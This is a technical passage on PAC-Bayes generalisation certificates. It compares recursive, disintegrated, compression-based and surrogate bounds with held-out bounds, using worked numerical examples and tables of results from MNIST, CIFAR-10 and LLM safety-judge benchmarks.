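The bound on a learned prior's own risk contains useful information that the ordinary split throws away. A prior trained on 30,000 examples and one trained on 30 enter the formula in the same way. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Recursive PAC-Bayes*, keep this information by bounding the posterior's risk relative to the prior's. For any γ between 0 and 1,

R(Q) = [ R(Q) − γ·R(P) ] + γ·R(P).

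The bracketed term is an excess risk, the amount by which the posterior's risk exceeds a scaled-down version of the prior's. The last term, like R(Q), is the risk of a randomised classifier, so the learner can split it again in the same way.

The learner divides the sample into T parts and starts from a data-free distribution Q₀. It then proceeds as follows:

1. Train Q₁ on the first part, with Q₀ as the prior. Bound its risk with the PAC-Bayes-kl theorem on the whole sample. This is legitimate because Q₁ is a posterior relative to Q₀, and a posterior may depend on any of the data.
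2. For each later part t, train Q_t with Q_{t−1} as the prior. Bound the excess risk of Q_t over γ·R(Q_{t−1}) on part t and all the parts after it, none of which influenced Q_{t−1}.
3. Add γ times the bound for Q_{t−1}. The sum is the bound for Q_t.

Each of the T bounds has a failure probability of δ/T. The value of γ at each step may depend only on earlier parts, although a learner can try a fixed list of values and divide δ among them.

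The excess risk needs its own inequality because it is not an average of numbers between 0 and 1. For each example, the learner draws one classifier from the old posterior and compares its error with the new classifier's. The difference is −γ if only the old one errs, 0 if neither does, 1 − γ if both do, and 1 if only the new one does. Let b₁, b₂ and b₃ be upper bounds on the probabilities that the difference is at least 0, at least 1 − γ, and equal to 1. The kl theorem supplies all three, and

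excess risk ≤ −γ + γ·b₁ + (1 − γ)·b₂ + γ·b₃.

If the two classifiers misclassify mostly the same examples, the first probability is close to 1 and the third is close to 0, and the kl theorem is tightest near these values. Most of the uncertainty is then in b₂, which is multiplied by 1 − γ.

Wu and colleagues set γ to 1/2 and used up to eight parts. On the 60,000 MNIST images, the first two parts had 469 images each, and the later ones roughly doubled in size up to 30,000. The first posterior had a certificate of 0.612. By the seventh step the certificate was 0.166. At the eighth, the bound on the excess was 0.074, and adding half of 0.166 gave a final certificate of 0.158. After seven halvings, the poor first certificate contributed less than 0.005 to the result. The table shows the random classifier's test error followed by its certificate:

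| Method | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Data-free prior | 0.335 / 0.457 | 0.384 / 0.464 |
| Prior from half the data | 0.371 / 0.408 | 0.413 / 0.440 |
| Prior from half the data, with excess risk | 0.151 / 0.192 | 0.285 / 0.342 |
| Recursive, 2 parts | 0.139 / 0.321 | 0.266 / 0.404 |
| Recursive, 4 parts | 0.109 / 0.203 | 0.213 / 0.293 |
| Recursive, 8 parts | 0.097 / 0.158 | 0.192 / 0.242 |

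The third row follows a proposal that Mhammedi's group also made in 2019. The learner uses the first half of the data to train both the prior and a single reference classifier, then bounds the posterior's excess risk over that classifier. The reference classifier's own risk bound needs no divergence term, but it can use only the second half. With two parts, the recursive method had a lower test error than this baseline but a looser certificate, and with eight parts it was better on both.

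These comparisons favour the recursive method partly because the baselines were weak. The ordinary split gave a certificate of 0.408 on MNIST, whereas Pérez-Ortiz's group had reached 0.028 with a prior trained on half of the same images. The recursive method's best result, 0.158, is more than five times as large. Nobody seems to have tested whether recursion still helps when the first prior is already an accurate network.

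### What a certificate is worth in held-out examples

García-Pérez and colleagues left learned priors out of their 2025 study. They argue that on harder tasks such as CIFAR-10, learning the prior amounts to using a train/test split with the added complexity of PAC-Bayes. The posteriors reported in 2021 barely diverged from their priors and performed no better.

The arithmetic supports them. In the running example, a Gibbs classifier with an empirical risk of 0.05 on 10,000 examples has a certificate of 0.107. Suppose the learner instead trains on 8,000 examples and makes 5% errors on the other 2,000. The kl form of the held-out bound is

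kl( R̂(h) ‖ R(h) ) ≤ ln(1/δ)/m

for m held-out examples, which gives 0.063. The exact binomial bound gives 0.059. Training on 2,000 fewer examples would have to raise the error rate from 5% to 9% before the split gave the worse guarantee.

Both bounds invert the same function, so a PAC-Bayes certificate can be converted into an equivalent number of held-out examples. For the same error rate, it is as tight as a held-out bound on

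m = n · ln(1/δ) / ( KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ) )

examples. In the running example this is 144, out of 10,000. For the 840,000-weight network with a data-free prior and a divergence of about 8,300, it is about 22, out of 60,000. The learner would be better off setting aside a few hundred images and training on all the others.

A learned prior improves this ratio but cannot bring it to 1. If the prior uses 8,000 of the 10,000 examples and the posterior equals the prior, the certificate at a 5% error rate is 0.071, compared with 0.063 for the held-out bound on the same 2,000 examples. The difference comes entirely from the term ln(2√n). For the certificate to reach 0.063, the posterior would have to lower the error on those 2,000 examples from 5% to 4.3% with zero divergence from the prior, or to 3.3% with a divergence of 10.

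The results of Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues show how little the posteriors moved. The next table gives the run with the lowest certificate for four of their combinations. The last column is the kl held-out bound for the prior's mean network at the same overall confidence, assuming that its error on the examples set aside equals its test error:

| Network and data | Data for the prior | Test error, prior's mean network | Test error, posterior | Divergence per example | Certificate | Held-out bound |
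|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 50% | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.0010 | 0.028 | 0.022 |
| Convolutional, MNIST | 50% | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.0001 | 0.016 | 0.012 |
| 9 layers, CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0.252 | 0.254 | 0.0035 | 0.290 | 0.259 |
| 15 layers, CIFAR-10 | 70% | 0.149 | 0.148 | 0.0003 | 0.167 | 0.157 |

The held-out bound is lower in every row, and it covers one fixed network instead of a randomised one. Some posteriors had lower test error than their priors. With the PAC-Bayes-λ objective, the nine-layer network's error fell from 0.252 to 0.231, but its certificate was 0.373.

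A held-out set also does not need to contain 30% or 50% of the data. The 15-layer network had a test error of 0.141 after ordinary training on 95% of CIFAR-10. At that error rate, 2,500 held-out examples give a bound of 0.160, or 0.168 if the same examples are also used to choose among 30 training configurations.

In *On the role of data in PAC-Bayes bounds*, minimising a bound with a learned prior also worked better as more of the data went into the prior, up to about 90%. With that split, a 20-layer residual network (which has shortcuts between layers) had an error of about 0.20 and a certificate of about 0.23 on CIFAR-10, while ordinary training gave an error of 0.16. If an ordinary network were trained on the same 90% and tested on the other 5,000 images, its held-out bound would be below 0.23 as long as its error on those images was below about 0.21.

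The paper concedes that anyone who only wants the tightest guarantee should use most of any extra data for learning and hold out a small fraction. It defends PAC-Bayes on the grounds that a held-out bound certifies a classifier without explaining why it generalises. A small divergence between the posterior and a prior learned from part of the data shows that the rest of the data changed the algorithm's answer very little. This is a good reason to study such bounds, but it doesn't help a user who only needs a low bound.

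Another reply is that certificates can select settings without a validation set. In more than 600 runs on a tenth of MNIST, Pérez-Ortiz's group found that lower certificates went with lower test errors. A held-out set can also select settings, but this adds the logarithm of the number of candidates to ln(1/δ).

### Small samples

The case for PAC-Bayes is strongest when there are only tens or hundreds of examples, because withholding any of them from training may reduce accuracy. *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* (2021) tests this case under conditions that favour every bound equally. The researchers generated 80,000 artificial two-class classification problems on a line, each with 30 or 60 examples. For each bound, they trained a separate neural network that takes a dataset as input and outputs a classifier or a posterior, to make that bound as low as possible on average.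 For the PAC-Bayes bounds, the network also learned how to build a prior from part of the dataset, and in some runs it learned the form of the bound itself.

The best PAC-Bayes bounds, which used 40% of the data to learn the prior, were slightly tighter than any held-out bound in the kl form. The exact binomial held-out bound, with 40% of the data for training and 60% for testing, was tighter still, but its classifiers had about twice the risk of the PAC-Bayes ones at the same split. The held-out method is therefore the better choice here only for a user who cares more about the guarantee than about the classifier's risk.

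The formulas also differ more on small samples. If a 30-example dataset leaves 18 examples for the bound, and the classifier makes no errors on them, the held-out binomial and kl bounds are both 0.12 at δ = 0.1, while the PAC-Bayes-kl certificate at zero divergence is 0.22. With one error, the binomial bound is 0.20 and the held-out kl bound is 0.24.

Part of this gap may be removable. Langford asked in his 2002 thesis whether the ln(2√n) term could be dropped, and the general case is still open. The 2021 paper proves that a wide family of PAC-Bayes bounds, derived by the same steps with different convex functions in place of the kl, cannot be tighter on average than the kl bound without that term. When the posterior equals the prior, this ideal bound is the kl form of the held-out bound. No bound in the family can therefore match the binomial bound, and matching it would require a new kind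 of proof. The experimental evidence is limited to one-dimensional problems and Gaussian distributions, but the theoretical limit applies to any model.

Real tasks with few examples often start from a pretrained model, which changes the picture. Kim, Gouk and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging is Secretly Certifiable*, combined existing networks by averaging their weights:

θ = α₁·θ₁ + … + α_k·θ_k.

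Here θ₁ to θ_k are the complete weights of k networks trained on other tasks, and the learner adjusts only the coefficients α. The prior and posterior are distributions over these few coefficients, so the divergence does not depend on the size of the networks. The source networks serve as a learned prior, and training them uses none of the new task's examples.

The image experiments merged seven versions of an 88-million-weight image model, each adapted to a different dataset, and learned the merging coefficients from 100 labelled examples of an eighth. With one coefficient per source network, ordinary training gave non-vacuous certificates. The best on MNIST was 0.360, for a test error of 0.135. With separate coefficients for every layer, ordinary training gave vacuous certificates on all five datasets. Minimising the bound made them non-vacuous but often raised the test error, for example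 from 0.292 to 0.471 on satellite images. Building the prior from half of the 100 examples reduced that error to 0.333 and the certificate from 0.744 to 0.483. On two of the five datasets, however, splitting the data this way made the certificate worse.

Kim and colleagues also compared a learned prior with training on half of the data and testing on the other half, using one coefficient per source network and samples of various sizes. The learned prior usually gave the better certificate. They attribute this to the learned-prior method using all the data, whereas the split trains on only half.

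The advantage depends on how tightly the learner calculates the held-out bound. In the layer-wise result on satellite images, the merged network had a test error of 0.333 and the certificate was 0.483. A network that made 17 errors on 50 held-out examples, an error rate of 0.34, would have a bound of 0.51 in the kl form, which is looser than the certificate, and an exact binomial bound of 0.47, which is tighter. Kim's group describes its held-out bound as a Chernoff bound, the kind that includes the kl form, so an exact calculation might have reversed some of the comparisons.

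The conversion into held-out examples shows why the two methods are so close here. With 100 examples, a divergence of 1 and δ = 0.05, a PAC-Bayes certificate is equivalent to 43 held-out examples. Withholding 43 of 100 examples would hurt most learners, whereas withholding 144 of 10,000 would hardly matter. PAC-Bayes is therefore most likely to give the tighter bound when there are about a hundred examples or fewer, the model has few adjustable parameters or a very good prior, and accuracy still rises steeply with more data. Once there are a few thousand examples to spare, the held-out bound is normally tighter, particularly for large networks. In his 2005 comparison, Langford found held-out bounds tighter than PAC-Bayes even with about 145 examples.

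A learner who is unsure whether to use a training-set bound or a held-out bound can use both. Langford worked out how to combine them in 2002. The simplest way is to compute each at δ/2 and report the smaller. For the 2,000 held-out examples with 5% errors, using δ/2 instead of δ raises the held-out bound only from 0.063 to 0.064.

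## Certificates for a single fixed classifier

A held-out bound covers the classifier the user will deploy. The PAC-Bayes certificates in the preceding sections cover a Gibbs classifier, which draws new weights for every prediction and so could give the same patient different diagnoses on different days. Users who want a fixed network usually take the posterior means as its weights, but the bound that the learner minimised does not cover that network. For linear classifiers and Dirichlet votes, the fixed classifier has at most twice the risk of the random one. The proof does not carry over to neural networks, because their outputs are not linear in the weights. The mean network often performs better in practice, as in the MNIST experiments of Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, but the certificate does not guarantee this. In a network with 840,000 weights, almost every draw lies about 917 standard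 deviations from the mean, so the Gibbs risk averages over networks far from the mean network.

A learner can obtain a certificate for a single fixed classifier by drawing once from the posterior and keeping the result, or by choosing a classifier with a very short description. It can also train a network in the ordinary way and bound how often the network's predictions differ from those of a second, certified classifier.

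### Drawing once from the posterior

A disintegrated bound is a PAC-Bayes bound for one classifier h that the learner draws from its posterior Q. Work on such bounds began in 2007 with Olivier Catoni and with Gilles Blanchard and François Fleuret. Omar Rivasplata and colleagues proved a general version in 2020. In the form that Bastian and colleagues use, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the sample and the draw of h,

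kl( R̂(h) ‖ R(h) ) ≤ [ ln( Q(h)/P(h) ) + ln(2√n/δ) ] / n.

The logarithm of the ratio of the posterior density to the prior density at the drawn point replaces the KL divergence, which is the average of this log-ratio over the posterior.

Like the proof of the PAC-Bayes-kl theorem, this proof starts from exp( n·kl(R̂(h)‖R(h)) ). The average of this quantity over samples and over classifiers drawn from the prior P is at most 2√n. If the learner draws h from Q instead, dividing the quantity by Q(h)/P(h) cancels the change of distribution, so the average is still at most 2√n. By Markov's inequality, the quotient exceeds 2√n/δ with probability at most δ, and taking logarithms gives the bound.

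The parameter δ now has to cover unlucky draws as well as unlucky samples, so a learner may not redraw until it gets a good certificate. The theorem covers only the posterior that the learning algorithm outputs, not all posteriors at once. The formula can be evaluated at the posterior mean, but the theorem does not cover that classifier, because a continuous posterior has probability zero of drawing exactly that point.

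Suppose the posterior in the running example, which has a divergence of 200, is the Gaussian prior with its centre moved. The log-ratio then has a Gaussian distribution across draws, with mean 200 and standard deviation 20. For 95% of draws, the certificate for the fixed classifier lies between 0.100 and 0.114, close to the 0.107 for the Gibbs classifier.

*A General Framework for the Practical Disintegration of PAC-Bayesian Bounds*, whose journal version appeared in 2024, replaces the log-ratio with a Rényi divergence, which depends on the whole of both distributions. For any λ > 1 chosen in advance, with probability at least 1 − δ over the sample and the draw,

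kl( R̂(h) ‖ R(h) ) ≤ [ D_λ(Q‖P) + ((2λ − 1)/(λ − 1))·ln(2/δ) + ln(2√n) ] / n,

where D_λ(Q‖P) = (1/(λ − 1)) · ln E_{h∼P}[ (Q(h)/P(h))^λ ].

The Rényi divergence is never smaller than the KL divergence and approaches it as λ approaches 1, but as it does, the factor in front of ln(2/δ) grows without limit. In the Gaussian example, D_λ is λ times the KL divergence, so at λ = 1.5 it is 300, and the certificate is 0.125. The log-ratio bound would be looser only for a draw more than 5.6 standard deviations above the average, so in practice it is tighter.

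The Rényi version is easier to minimise. If the learner writes the draw as h = m + σv, where m is the posterior mean and v is standard Gaussian noise, the gradient of the log-ratio with respect to m is (m + σv)/σ². Only the m term is useful, and with 840,000 weights and a KL divergence of 200, the noise term σv is about 46 times as long. The Rényi divergence does not depend on the draw, so its gradient has no such noise.

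### A majority vote drawn once

In September 2026, Bastian and colleagues applied both disintegrated bounds to the Dirichlet method of Zantedeschi and colleagues, whose certificate covers a majority vote that redraws its weights for every prediction. The new algorithm works as follows:

1. Start with a Dirichlet prior that has all its parameters at 0.5, and with random positive parameters αⱼ for the posterior.
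2. For each mini-batch, draw one weight vector from the posterior and compute the error of that single vote, with a steep S-shaped curve in place of the 0-1 loss.
3. Insert this error and the penalty into the bound, and adjust the parameters αⱼ by gradient descent.
4. After training, draw one last weight vector, fix it, and compute the certificate with the 0-1 loss on all the training data.

The log-ratio penalty has the closed form ln( B(β)/B(α) ) + Σⱼ (αⱼ − βⱼ)·ln ρⱼ, where βⱼ are the prior's parameters, ρⱼ are the drawn weights, and B is the normalising constant of the Dirichlet distribution.

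In the earlier example with three voters, each wrong on a different third of the inputs, the redrawn vote had a certificate of 0.039 on 10,000 examples when all three posterior parameters were 10. If the vote is instead drawn once and kept fixed, it errs on a third of all inputs when one voter holds more than half of the weight, and otherwise never errs. About 91% of drawn votes never err, and their certificate is about 0.001. The other 9% have a certificate of about 0.35, so the user can tell that the draw was bad.

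Bastian's group compared the methods on 15 datasets with ten runs each, using λ = 1.5 in the Rényi version. The table gives the test error, the certificate and the training time in seconds for six of them:

| Dataset | Binomial bound | Dirichlet, redrawn | One draw, log-ratio | One draw, Rényi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | 0.011 / 0.114 / 386 | 0.013 / 0.047 / 335 | 0.019 / 0.060 / 455 | 0.020 / 0.066 / 129 |
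| cod-RNA | 0.124 / 0.362 / 3,365 | 0.128 / 0.159 / 3,312 | 0.147 / 0.182 / 549 | 0.169 / 0.202 / 782 |
| Adult | 0.162 / 0.410 / 1,456 | 0.223 / 0.248 / 1,795 | 0.241 / 0.268 / 603 | 0.241 / 0.273 / 438 |
| Splice | 0.071 / 0.464 / 100 | 0.144 / 0.321 / 122 | 0.101 / 0.293 / 159 | 0.106 / 0.317 / 66 |
| MNIST | 0.145 / 0.308 / 5,443 | 0.149 / 0.159 / 5,043 | 0.148 / 0.160 / 2,338 | 0.148 / 0.166 / 2,160 |
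| Fashion-MNIST | 0.213 / 0.443 / 4,856 | 0.214 / 0.226 / 4,590 | 0.214 / 0.226 / 1,786 | 0.214 / 0.233 / 1,658 |

The log-ratio version had a lower certificate than the Rényi version on all 15 datasets. The redrawn vote's certificate was lower still on 14 of them, usually by a small margin. On the other dataset, Splice, its certificate varied so much between runs (a standard deviation of 0.23) that some of the runs probably failed. Both fixed votes also had lower certificates than the binomial method on every dataset. On Adult, both fixed votes had an error of 0.2407 in every run, which, as noted earlier, suggests that the vote gives everyone the same answer. Their certificates of about 0.27 are valid, but such a classifier is useless.

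The time saved comes mostly from avoiding the exact formula for the expected error. A redrawn vote that averages ten sampled weight vectors instead of using that formula took 2,264 seconds on MNIST, about as long as the fixed votes. The log-ratio version was the slowest method on Mushrooms and two other datasets. Bastian and colleagues attribute this to its noisier objective.

For the datasets with more than two classes, the algorithm grows trees on each half of the data and uses the other half to weight them. This produces two fixed votes, and the certificate covers the average of their risks. A user who deploys only one vote can still get a guarantee for it, because the proof first bounds each vote separately on its own half. If the two votes perform alike, those bounds are about as tight as the joint one.

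### Groups that the average hides

A guarantee on the average error can conceal a complete failure on a small group. In one dataset on oil spills, 96% of the examples belong to one class, so a classifier that always predicts that class has an error of only 0.04. *PAC-Bayesian Bounds on Constrained f-Entropic Risk Measures* minimises a disintegrated bound on a risk that gives more weight to the groups with the most errors. For groups A with shares π(A) of the data, and a number α between 0 and 1, this risk is

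R_α(h) = the largest value of Σ_A ρ(A)·R_A(h), over all weights ρ that sum to 1 with ρ(A) ≤ π(A)/α.

R_A(h) is the risk of h within group A. At α = 1 this is the ordinary risk, and for very small α it is the risk on the worst group. The oil-spill classifier above has a risk of 0.4 at α = 0.1 and 1 at α = 0.04. The paper's general definition also limits how far ρ can move from π.

Fixing the classifier makes this risk easy to compute on the sample. For a random classifier, the learner would have to average over the posterior before finding the worst weights, and it can only estimate that average. With G groups of m_A examples each, the simpler of the paper's two bounds is

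R_α(h) ≤ R̂_α(h) + √( Σ_A π(A)·[ ln⁺( Q(h)/P(h) ) + ln(2G√m_A/δ) ] / (2α·m_A) ),

where ln⁺ is the logarithm with negative values set to zero. With 1,000 examples in the oil-spill proportions, δ = 0.05 and a log-ratio of zero, the added term is 0.09 at α = 0.9, 0.26 at α = 0.1 and 0.84 at α = 0.01. A user who wants protection for very small groups therefore needs much more data.

The experiments trained small neural networks on four imbalanced datasets, using half of the training data for the prior. The bound with one group per class gave the best F-scores, which measure accuracy in a way that accounts for rare classes. The largest α always gave the lowest bound but usually not the best F-score, so a learner cannot choose α by minimising the certificate.

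Minimising the bound probably contributed little to these results. The prior had a standard deviation of 0.001 per weight, and the learning rate for the posterior was 10⁻⁸. The optimiser, Adam, changes each weight by roughly the learning rate per step, so a thousand steps would move a weight by only about 1% of that standard deviation. The final classifier was therefore essentially a draw from the prior. The learner also chose the prior from several candidates by their performance on the sample used in the bound, which is valid only if the learner divides δ among the candidates.

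### Rebuilding a classifier from a few examples

A learner can bound the error of a deterministic classifier without a posterior if a short description identifies the classifier, because the Occam bound then applies. The description can be a list of training examples, an idea called sample compression that Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth introduced in 1986. For example, anyone can reconstruct a support vector machine from its support vectors, the training points on or inside the margin.

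Suppose that a fixed procedure rebuilds the classifier h from k of the n examples. For any given choice of k examples, the other n − k act as a held-out set, and the learner pays for having chosen among the C(n,k) possible subsets. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, use this version, which holds for all subsets at once:

R(h) ≤ R̂ᶜ(h) + √( [ ln C(n,k) + 2·ln(k + 1) + ln(π²/6) + ln(2√(n − k)/δ) ] / (2(n − k)) ).

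R̂ᶜ(h) is the empirical risk on the examples outside the subset. For a subset of 100 of the 10,000 examples, ln C(n,k) is 557, or about 5.6 per example in the subset, and the added term is 0.17. If h makes no errors on the other 9,900, the binary kl form gives a certificate of 0.056.

Pick-to-Learn, which Dario Paccagnan, Marco Campi and Simone Garatti presented in 2023, turns almost any learning algorithm into one of this kind. Before seeing the data, the user fixes an initial classifier, a deterministic training procedure and a test that each example must pass, such as a loss below a threshold. The algorithm then runs as follows:

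1. Start with an empty set T and the initial classifier.
2. Apply the current classifier to every example outside T. If all of them pass the test, stop and output the classifier.
3. Otherwise, move the example with the highest loss into T, train a new classifier on T alone, and return to step 2.

The certificate depends only on the size of T, the sample size and δ. It bounds the probability that a new example would fail the test. With a suitable threshold every misclassified example fails, so the certificate also bounds the error rate. A new example that fails would have entered T if it had been in the sample. Since the examples are interchangeable, this happens with a probability of about |T|/n on average, and the theorem adds a margin for confidence. When T contains 100 of 10,000 examples, the certificate is about 0.013, compared with 0.056 from the general formula. The general formula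 gives a larger value because it allows for any way of choosing the subset, whereas Pick-to-Learn would choose the same T again if the user deleted any examples outside T.

The method requires retraining the classifier each time an example or batch of examples enters T. The certificate also grows with every addition, so the method works best when a small set of difficult examples determines the classifier. Starting from a pretrained network helps, provided its training did not use the sample.

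A hypernetwork, a network that outputs the weights of another network, can do the rebuilding in one step. *Generalization Bounds via Meta-Learned Model Representations* (Leblanc et al., 2025) trains a hypernetwork on many related tasks, then freezes it. For a new task, one part of the system selects a few examples and produces a short message, and another part turns these into the weights of a classifier. The bound's complexity term depends on the examples and the message, but not on the size of the classifier. Five of 1,000 examples and a 20-bit message contribute about 44 nats to this term, whether the classifier has a thousand weights or a million. The guarantee holds even if the new task does not resemble the old ones, but the classifier will then have a high empirical risk.

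### Describing a fine-tuned language model in bits

The description can also be the weights themselves, if the learner can store them in very few bits. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) applies this to safety judges, which are language models that label another model's outputs as safe or unsafe. Fine-tuning adapts existing judges, with up to 8 billion weights, to a particular set of safety rules, so only the bits needed to describe the change count towards the bound.

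The usual tool for such fine-tuning is LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to each layer. These corrections still take 0.8 million to 28 million bits after compression. Lamb and colleagues use a far smaller variant they call LoRA-GT. In its smallest form, the learner trains one number per layer, rounds each to −1, 0 or 1 times a common scale, and stores the scale in 16 bits. For a judge with 32 layers, this takes 2 × 32 + 16 = 80 bits, plus a few bits for the random seed and the chosen settings. Storing a separate scale for each layer would take 576 bits.

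A description of L bits has a KL term of at most

( L + ⌊log₂L⌋ + 2⌊log₂(⌊log₂L⌋ + 1)⌋ + 1 ) · ln 2,

where the terms after L encode the length, so that no description is a prefix of another. For 80 bits the KL term is 63. If the judge has an empirical risk of 0.16 on 792 examples, its certificate is about 0.35 with 80 bits and 0.66 with 576.

The learner trains the correction in the ordinary way and uses the bound only afterwards, to choose among settings such as the number of bits per value. It adds the few bits needed to record that choice to the description. The table gives the range over five judges, with the test errors after rounding:

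| Benchmark | Training examples | Test error, LoRA | Test error, LoRA-GT | Certificate, LoRA-GT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 0.087–0.112 | 0.143–0.204 | 0.360–0.395 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 0.080–0.116 | 0.134–0.202 | 0.258–0.305 |
| Aegis | 28,984 | 0.106–0.118 | 0.139–0.282 | 0.178–0.322 |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 0.140–0.146 | 0.162–0.213 | 0.169–0.226 |

Ordinary LoRA had a vacuous certificate in every case, even with 300,000 examples. Lamb's group also certified the Brier score, the squared difference between the judge's stated probability and the true label, which matters when a system acts on a probability threshold. The judge's size had little effect on the certificates. Rounding to 2 bits per value worked best on the two small benchmarks, and 4 bits worked best on the larger ones, where the extra bits are spread over more examples.

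On the small benchmarks, the certificates are much looser than a held-out bound could be. By the conversion from the previous section, a KL term of 63 on 792 examples is equivalent to about 34 held-out examples. Suppose a user set aside 200 of the 792, trained an ordinary LoRA judge on the rest, and found 22 errors among the 200. The exact binomial bound would be about 0.15, or 0.25 if training on fewer examples raised the number of errors to 40. Lamb and colleagues argue that held-out bounds use up scarce labelled data and do not show which model properties are associated with good generalisation. The second argument is stronger here, because compressing the judge enough to certify it raised its error on Egida by more than half for four of the five models.

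### Networks trained without a bound

Each method so far restricts the classifier, either by keeping it close to a prior or by making it easy to describe. Bazinet and colleagues leave the network as it is and train a second classifier, the surrogate, which has a certificate of its own. The network can err on an input only if the surrogate errs or the two disagree. If f is the network and h the surrogate, then

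R(f) ≤ R(h) + Pr[ f and h predict different labels ].

The learner can bound the first term with any of the methods above. It can estimate the second from unlabelled examples alone and apply the exact binomial bound to the number of disagreements.

They tested this on a convolutional network for MNIST with a test error of 0.005 and an 18-layer residual network for CIFAR-10 with a test error of 0.058. The certificates hold with 99% confidence:

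| Surrogate | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained on a random part of the data | 0.018 | 0.174 |
| Compressed fine-tuning of a pretrained network | 0.035 | 0.351 |
| Pick-to-Learn | 0.039 | 0.571 |
| PAC-Bayes, with a learned prior | 0.048 | 0.281 |
| Best method for selecting informative examples | 0.215 | 0.817 |

The best surrogate used neither compression theory nor PAC-Bayes. When the learner picks the training examples at random, the bound needs no penalty for the selection, and the remaining examples are an ordinary held-out set.

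The sum cannot be lower than the surrogate's own certificate, however much better the network is. On CIFAR-10, the PAC-Bayes surrogate had a certificate of 0.140, and adding the disagreement term doubled it to 0.281. The unlabelled set was 9,000 training images (18%) with their labels ignored. If the learner had used those labels, an error rate of 0.058 on these images would have given a held-out bound of about 0.064. The method is therefore useful mainly when labels are expensive and unlabelled examples are plentiful.

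The disagreement term is also useful without a certified surrogate. If a company wants to replace a language model with a version stored at lower precision, this term alone bounds how much the error can rise. For two language models fine-tuned to classify Amazon reviews, the bound on this increase was about 0.02 for the 4-bit versions.

Göring, Zhang and colleagues obtain tighter certificates in *Escaping Parameter Space* (October 2026) with a surrogate that needs no training of its own. They split the data into five parts and train the network five more times, leaving out a different part each time. For each of these networks, the surrogate classifies an image by the labels of the training images closest to it in the network's last hidden layer. The certificate is the sum of bounds on three quantities: the surrogate's error on the part left out, its disagreement with the network it was built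 from, and that network's disagreement with the final one on unlabelled images.

On CIFAR-10, an 18-layer residual network had a certificate of 0.130 and a test error of 0.047, and a 50-layer one had a certificate of 0.124 and a test error of 0.043. For the larger network, the three observed rates were 0.057, 0.018 and 0.012, and the rest of the certificate was the allowance for sampling error. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the certificate was 0.446 and the test error was 0.194.

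These bounds also rest on held-out data. Each of the five networks has 10,000 labelled images that it did not see in training, so the learner could measure its error on them directly and skip the nearest-neighbour rule. If a network misclassified 6% of these images, its exact binomial bound at δ = 0.05 would be about 0.064. Adding the bound on its disagreement with the final network would certify the final network too. The nearest-neighbour route is useful for diagnosing problems with a network. For a small vision transformer on CIFAR-100, all three terms were large, at 0.437, 0.202 and 0.354. The network had not learned to place images of the same class together, and leaving out a fifth of the data changed its prediction on about a third of the images.

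## When the minimised bound is still a guarantee

A certificate for either a random or a fixed classifier is a guarantee only if the learner met the theorem's conditions at every step, from choosing the prior to the last calculation. Mistakes usually happen before training, when the learner sets up the prior, or after it, when the learner computes the number to report, and seldom during training itself. Most of them are easy to fix.

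### Freedom during training

The PAC-Bayes-kl theorem holds for all posteriors at once, so the learner may stop early, reweight the divergence or minimise a different objective without losing the guarantee. Dziugaite and Roy minimised the logistic loss, which is unbounded, so the theorem does not cover it. They also let the prior's variance vary continuously during training, although their bound permits only values from a fixed list. The guarantee still held because they computed the reported bound after training, using the 0-1 loss and a variance from the list.

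A poor search makes the certificate loose but not false. In one experiment with random labels, the penalty alone came to 1.35, so the bound was true but useless, since an error rate cannot exceed 1. Returning to the prior would have given a training error of about 0.5, a divergence of zero and a certificate of about 0.51, but gradient descent did not find that solution in 500,000 steps.

The learner may also use the bound to decide when to stop. Langford and Caruana, in *(Not) Bounding the True Error*, tracked the bound while they trained networks with two hidden units, on 100 artificial examples and on 200 examples from the Adult dataset. On both problems the bound was lowest after about 12,000 presentations of a training example. The true error was lowest after about 6,000 on the artificial problem and 18,000 on Adult. Stopping at the lowest bound would have kept the guarantee valid both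 times, but would not have given the most accurate network.

### Choices that change the prior or the formula

Other settings are part of the theorem. The architecture, the random initial weights and the noise level all help to define the prior P, and a fixed λ is part of Catoni's formula. A learner who tries several values of a setting and keeps the one with the lowest certificate can't use the guarantee for a single value fixed in advance. A union bound over the k options corrects for this by adding ln k to the divergence.

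Langford and Caruana point out that their prior gives zero weight to every network structure except the one they train. Trying ten architectures therefore means using ten priors, and the bound must be corrected for the choice among them. The same applies to ten random seeds if the prior is centred on the initial weights. The learning rate, batch size and number of steps affect only the posterior, so tuning them needs no correction. Tuning on examples that the bound does not use also avoids the correction.

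For the prior's variance, Dziugaite and Roy used the list

λⱼ = 0.1·exp(−j/100), for j = 1, 2, 3, …

The list is infinite, so δ cannot be divided equally among its values. The j-th value gets a failure probability of 6δ/(π²j²), and these shares add up to δ. Using the j-th value adds a penalty of 2·ln j + ln(π²/6) to the divergence. Training began at a variance of e⁻⁶ (a standard deviation of 0.05), which corresponds to j = 370. The penalty there is 12.3, compared with a divergence of more than 5,000.

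Neighbouring values on this list differ by only 1% because the learner has to round the variance to a value on the list after training. For a fixed posterior over 471,000 weights, moving the variance half a percent from its best value adds about 3 to the divergence. If neighbouring values differed by a factor of e, rounding could add more than 25,000. Making the list a hundred times finer adds a penalty of only 2·ln 100, or 9.2.

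Choosing among 100 options with equal shares of the failure probability has the same effect on the bound as adding ln 100, or about 4.6, to the divergence. In the running example, with 10,000 examples, an empirical risk of 0.05 and a divergence of 200, this raises the certificate from 0.107 to 0.108. The correction matters more when the divergence is close to zero, as it often is with a learned prior. If the posterior equals a prior trained on 8,000 of the 10,000 examples, the same choice raises the certificate from 0.071 to 0.078.

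García-Pérez and colleagues tried prior standard deviations between 0.02 and 0.08 and mention no correction for choosing among them. They should have included one, but it would hardly change their results. With 60,000 images, correcting for even 100 candidate values would raise their best MNIST certificate of 0.315 by less than 0.0001.

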